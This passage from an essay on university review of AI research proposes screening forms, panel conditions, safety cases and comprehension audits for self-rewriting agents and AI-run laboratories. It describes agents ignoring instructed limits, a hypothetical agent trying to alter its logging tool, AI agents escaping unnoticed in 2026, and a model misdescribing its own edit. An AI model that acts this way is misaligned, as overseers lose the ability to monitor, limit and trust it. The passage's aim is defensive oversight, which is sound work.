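Who should review a project depends mainly on its setting. For the AI-run chemistry laboratory, the university's safety office already knows about fires and toxic gases, but its rules may not suit an unattended system. *Safe-SDL* (2026) notes that traditional laboratory safety assumes a person is present to intervene at critical moments. It also warns that a model may describe a procedure fluently without understanding its physical effects.

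The laboratory and the AI system may be at different universities. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, set up a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that when agents act across institutions, it becomes unclear who is accountable for a decision. The two universities should agree on who is accountable before the first experiment.

A university could refer a project to a committee on control if the system can modify itself, has broad permissions or is harmful by design. Among the six examples, this rule selects exactly the four that such a committee would want to review. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence that the rule would work in general, because the examples were chosen rather than sampled from a university's research.

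### Screening a thousand projects

Even a good rule produces mostly false alarms when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a university has 1,000 AI projects a year and 10 of them are of concern. Its form catches 90% of the projects of concern (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the others (its specificity). These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Genuine referrals: 10 × 0.90 = 9

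False alarms: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

Share of referrals that are genuine: 9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

The form refers about 58 projects, and roughly 49 of them are harmless. If every referred project went straight to a full review taking 20 hours of staff and expert time, the university would spend about 1,170 hours a year, or around two-thirds of a full-time post.

A half-hour call with a specialist could precede the full review. If the specialist recognised 90% of the genuine cases and cleared 90% of the false alarms, about 13 projects would go to full review. The total time would fall to about 290 hours, but on average the university would miss two of the ten projects of concern instead of one.

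| Screening method | Projects sent on | Genuine cases among them | Genuine share | Genuine cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The form described above | 58.5 | 9 | 15% | 1 |
| The same form with 99% specificity | 18.9 | 9 | 48% | 1 |
| The same form with 90% specificity | 108 | 9 | 8% | 1 |
| The form described above, then a call | 13 | 8.1 | 62% | 1.9 |

The form's specificity makes a large difference to the workload, so vague questions are expensive. "Does your project use AI agents?" would bring in half the computer science department. Five concrete questions would do better:

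1. Can the system change its own code, weights or instructions without a person approving each change?
2. Can it use an open network, passwords, money or equipment without a person approving each use?
3. Have you trained or instructed it to deceive, sabotage, avoid monitoring or attack computers?
4. Will you train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations?
5. Where will the system act, and who can stop it there?

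A researcher could answer these questions in five minutes. A "yes" to any of the first four would lead to the call, and the specialist would know from the fifth answer whom else to involve.

The application for a computing cluster account is an obvious place for the form. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counted 87 clusters at German institutions, nine of which gave access on a simple request. Five more questions would add little to an application. But some researchers never use a cluster. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes academics in the United States who use workstations in their own laboratories and pay for access to commercial models. The university should therefore also attach the form to thesis registrations and to expense claims for access to commercial models.

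Some researchers will wrongly answer "no". In the example, about 940 projects pass the form and one of them is of concern. If the university audited a quarter of those 940, the most that the American pathogen policy allows, it would check about 235 projects and have a one-in-four chance of including the one of concern. Asking cluster staff to report suspicious jobs might work better, although they would miss jobs run elsewhere.

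There is evidence that university committees lack the expertise for this. The Ada Lovelace Institute found gaps in expertise and training, and *EthicAlly* (2025) summarises similar complaints from the social sciences about badly prepared reviewers and a "tick box exercise". About 13 full reviews a year would at least give a specialist panel regular practice, which most German committees for security-relevant research don't get. A university with 100 projects would have only one or two full reviews a year and should share a panel with its neighbours. Regular practice and shared panels could plausibly be enough, but nobody has tested this for self-modifying agents.

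### The self-rewriting agent under review

The student answers "yes" to the first question on the form. On the call, the specialist learns that the agent will edit its scaffold unattended for two days, and asks for a full application.

**Application.** Her application is two or three pages long. She names the model, the exercises and the scoring formula, lists the files that the agent may change, and explains how she plans to stop a run. She includes a short safety case to show that nothing can leave the container during the run. She also states what she hopes to publish, because the panel will decide about publication separately.

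Two experts who don't work for the student's PI test the project. A security engineer spends an afternoon trying to get out of the container, with help from the strongest agent available, and an AI researcher from another group looks for loopholes in the scoring formula. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that a human who approves in name only can create an illusion of accountability. An approver needs enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene, so the panel has to pay for the engineer's afternoon or give the engineer time off from other duties.

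**Conditions.** The panel approves the project subject to five conditions:

| Condition | What the student must do |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Run a downloaded model in a container with no network connection |
| Narrow permissions | Let the agent write only to its scaffold, and keep the scoring code out of its reach |
| Spending limits | Set the scheduler to end the job after 24 rounds or 48 hours |
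| Logs | Have the host machine record every command, where the agent can't alter the record |
| Authority to stop | Name herself by day and a cluster operator by night, either of whom may end the job without asking anyone |

An experiment can succeed under conditions like these. Fan and colleagues provided a workspace that blocked any code that loaded a model, started a process or used the network. Each session allowed up to 20 runs of the model and 200 pieces of code. The model still improved itself, though one successful experiment can't show that every project could work within such limits.

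Limits should hold even if the agent ignores them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ignored explicit instructions about how long their papers should be and how long to explore ideas. They happened to use less than half of their budget for calling models, but an agent that disregards a page limit may also disregard a spending limit, so the scheduler has to enforce the spending limit.

Naming a responsible person has a precedent in finance. Regulators have long required financial firms to name supervisors for their automated systems, according to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. But naming someone is not enough, because that person may not notice a problem. When AI agents escaped in July 2026, no agent alerted a researcher, and the developer didn't notice until one of the targets, another AI company, began to trace the attack. The operator on duty therefore needs an alarm from a separate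 monitoring program, which should also stop the job automatically if nobody responds.

**Incident reporting.** In round 11 of the approved run, the agent tries to change the logging tool. It fails because the log is on the host machine, which records the attempt. The student has to report this within 24 hours, although no harm has occurred. She doesn't have to report each failed package installation, only send the panel a total at the end. The panel shouldn't punish her for the report, or the next student will have a reason to stay silent. It asks her to keep that version of the agent for study but not to let it produce further versions.

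**Renewed review.** A few months later, the student wants the agent to rewrite its improvement procedure as well as its tools. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes such a system from Meta, the University of British Columbia and other institutions. One part of the program does the task, and another modifies the whole program, including itself. The approach also worked on tasks other than programming. On predicting which papers a conference would accept, the system's score rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established fixed system.

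This is a material change because the panel relied on a procedure that could now be edited. Using a stronger model, adding a network connection, running more rounds or giving permission to edit the weights would also be material changes, but changing the colours of her charts would not. If she is unsure about a change, she can ask the panel's chair, who should answer within a day so that she isn't tempted to guess.

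If the researcher wanted the model to edit its own weights, the panel would also need to know whether an edit had weakened the model's safeguards. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, quotes Fan and colleagues as recommending that every self-made model be evaluated "for safety as well as for the task" and then confirmed by a person before use. It also reports that their experiment measured accuracy and whether the model finished its answers. The panel could require the researcher to test the model on a fixed set of dangerous requests after each accepted edit, and to stop if it refuses fewer of them.

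**Release of code.** The scaffold leaves the container only after another decision. The student runs a set of hacking exercises in a test environment with the strongest model she can rent, once using the original scaffold and once using the evolved one. The panel has to approve this test separately because it needs a network connection to the model's provider. If the two scores are about the same, she publishes everything. If the evolved scaffold does much better, the panel might advise her to publish the paper and the results but share the code only with researchers whose identity and purpose the university has checked. In countries that strongly protect academic freedom, the panel may be able to advise this but not require it.

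A laboratory head might predict that ambitious students will do the work at a company instead, as some already do. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports on an interview study in which people suggested why universities are more sceptical about recursive self-improvement. One explanation was that researchers who believe in it leave for companies, where they can influence its course. Researchers therefore have other reasons to move, probably including better computers, but the interviews don't show that review would make no difference. The claim that a two-week delay matters less to them than a company's salary and hardware is a judgement, and a university could ask departing researchers about it.

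### Safety cases for AI scientists

The AI-run chemistry laboratory needs a stricter version of this review because a mistake can cause an explosion, and restoring an earlier file would not undo the damage. King, who led the development of the early robot scientists Adam and Eve, proposes that institutions require a documented scientific and safety case before they deploy an advanced AI scientist, a system that forms hypotheses, tests them and interprets the results. Institutions should also require independent evaluation, limited permissions, continuous monitoring, complete records, regular reassessment and a way to suspend the system immediately.

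His main argument is that a safe model can become dangerous when somebody connects it to purchasing systems or laboratory equipment. The safety case must therefore cover the model, instruments, software and people together. It must also cover sequences of actions, because an AI planner may combine individually permitted steps into an unsafe procedure.

Suppose the AI system is allowed to heat a mixture to 80 °C and to add any of twelve approved solvents, one of which boils at 65 °C. A list of permitted actions would let the system add that solvent and heat the mixture to 80 °C. A temperature cut-off that the system can't override would protect the laboratory if technicians set it for the solvent in use. King wants such interlocks and the emergency stop to be independent of the AI system, however intelligent it is.

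He also proposes a responsibility map. Before work starts, the institution writes down who may authorise each type of experiment, who monitors it, who can suspend it, who checks the conclusions, who investigates failures, who reports incidents and who is legally and ethically accountable. This takes little effort and would address confusion about who is responsible when the AI system is at one university and the robots are at another.

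King would reserve human authorisation for hazardous or irreversible actions, because he concludes that having a person approve every step could slow research without making it more reliable. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, with the greatest losses in decision-making. The experiments support his doubts about constant approval, but they didn't test the rest of his scheme. Independent interlocks have long been used in engineering, while the case for combining all these measures in a university laboratory rests mostly on his experience and reasoning.

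### Checking whether people understand the work

Reviewers can learn from a safety case what should happen in an experiment, but not whether the researchers understand what their agents have produced. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test this. They start from the 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and argue that the approval it requires is meaningless if the person giving it doesn't understand the change being approved.

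An auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new training method, and studies its records before telling the people responsible. Those people must then attend a meeting at short notice and explain the design, code and process in depth, without using AI to produce their answers. They must also know the results well, but they aren't expected to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the field can.

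The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause the release and internal use of any system that depends on the work until the team has corrected the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Individuals face no punishment, partly so that they have less reason to bluff.

The number of audits needed depends on how much of the work the people responsible don't understand. If they don't understand a quarter of it, the chance that 17 random audits all miss the problem is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If they don't understand 5% of it, auditors need 90 random audits to be equally sure of finding at least one case.

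The evidence that people are losing track comes from public software projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined proposed code changes at 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Over roughly the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code.

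These figures fit the idea that reviewers are overstretched, but they don't measure understanding. If reviewers write as many comments as before on 2.83 times as much code, the number of comments per line falls to 35% of its earlier level, which almost exactly matches the decline for AI-assisted changes. Reviewers may be working as hard as ever while a growing share of the code gets little attention. Among changes without detected AI use, the share that received some human review stayed at about 80%. No company has tried the audits yet, so there is no evidence that they would improve understanding.

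Bodkin and colleagues designed the scheme for frontier companies and think it may be hard to extend because expert auditors are scarce. Universities have an advantage because the proposed meeting resembles a thesis defence, which academics already know how to conduct. An examiner could choose eight of the student's 24 rounds at random and ask her to explain the edits. If she didn't understand the edits in six rounds, the examiner would have a 94% chance of picking at least one of those rounds.

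The student would have to read the edit itself rather than repeat the agent's explanation, which could be wrong. *Self-WSP* describes a case in which the model claimed that its edit reversed an earlier scaling of its weights by a particular number, but the model had only reused an average it had just read.

The timing of approval needs adjusting, because the auditors want evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, and the loop can adopt an edit overnight, before anyone has understood it. A university could instead treat the student's decision to use or publish the final version as the approval. She would then have to understand the edits by that time, which is demanding but possible for 24 rounds. It would not be possible for a run with thousands of edits, and the panel could reasonably consider this when it sets the number of rounds.

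### The search for agreed warning signs

Reviewers would also like to know when ordinary self-improvement is turning into something more serious, but there is no accepted answer. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced a project to fill part of this gap, with an initial grant of $875,000 and the Future of Life Institute as a partner. The institute acknowledges that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It wants to work with developers, evaluators and governments on risk thresholds, procedures for monitoring systems and escalating concerns, and guidance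 for managing the risks. It expects self-improvement to develop through many small gains in models, tools and the software that connects them, so a single test is unlikely to be enough.

Agreement may be difficult. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion. For example, a rule against more than 100 rounds of self-editing is easy to enforce, but a system might become dangerous after five rounds or still be harmless after 100.

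A university doesn't have to wait for a general theory. It could begin with provisional signs and connect each one to a modest response:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A self-edit brings a sudden gain that nobody can explain | Hold the new version until a person has read the edit |
| The agent tries to change its logs, its scoring code or its limits | Stop the run and report it |
| Later versions make better improvements to a standard agent than earlier ones did | Test every few rounds and tell the panel |
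| The gains carry over to a much stronger model | Review the code before release |

These signs are suggestions based on cases in the literature, and some would give false alarms. How researchers measure the gains also matters. Over the five generations in *Recursive Self-Editing*, accuracy rose by 2.50 points on the test the loop used to accept edits, but by only 1.45 points on separate problems. Measuring only on the loop's own test would have overestimated the improvement by about 70%.

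Better records would help to replace such guesses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges policymakers to learn more about how far companies have automated AI research. Universities can't supply the companies' data, but they could publish anonymised records of their own reviews, including the number of rounds, the gains on separate tests, the attempts to cross a boundary and the false alarms. Records of false alarms would be particularly useful, because companies rarely publish them and nobody can set a sensible threshold without them.
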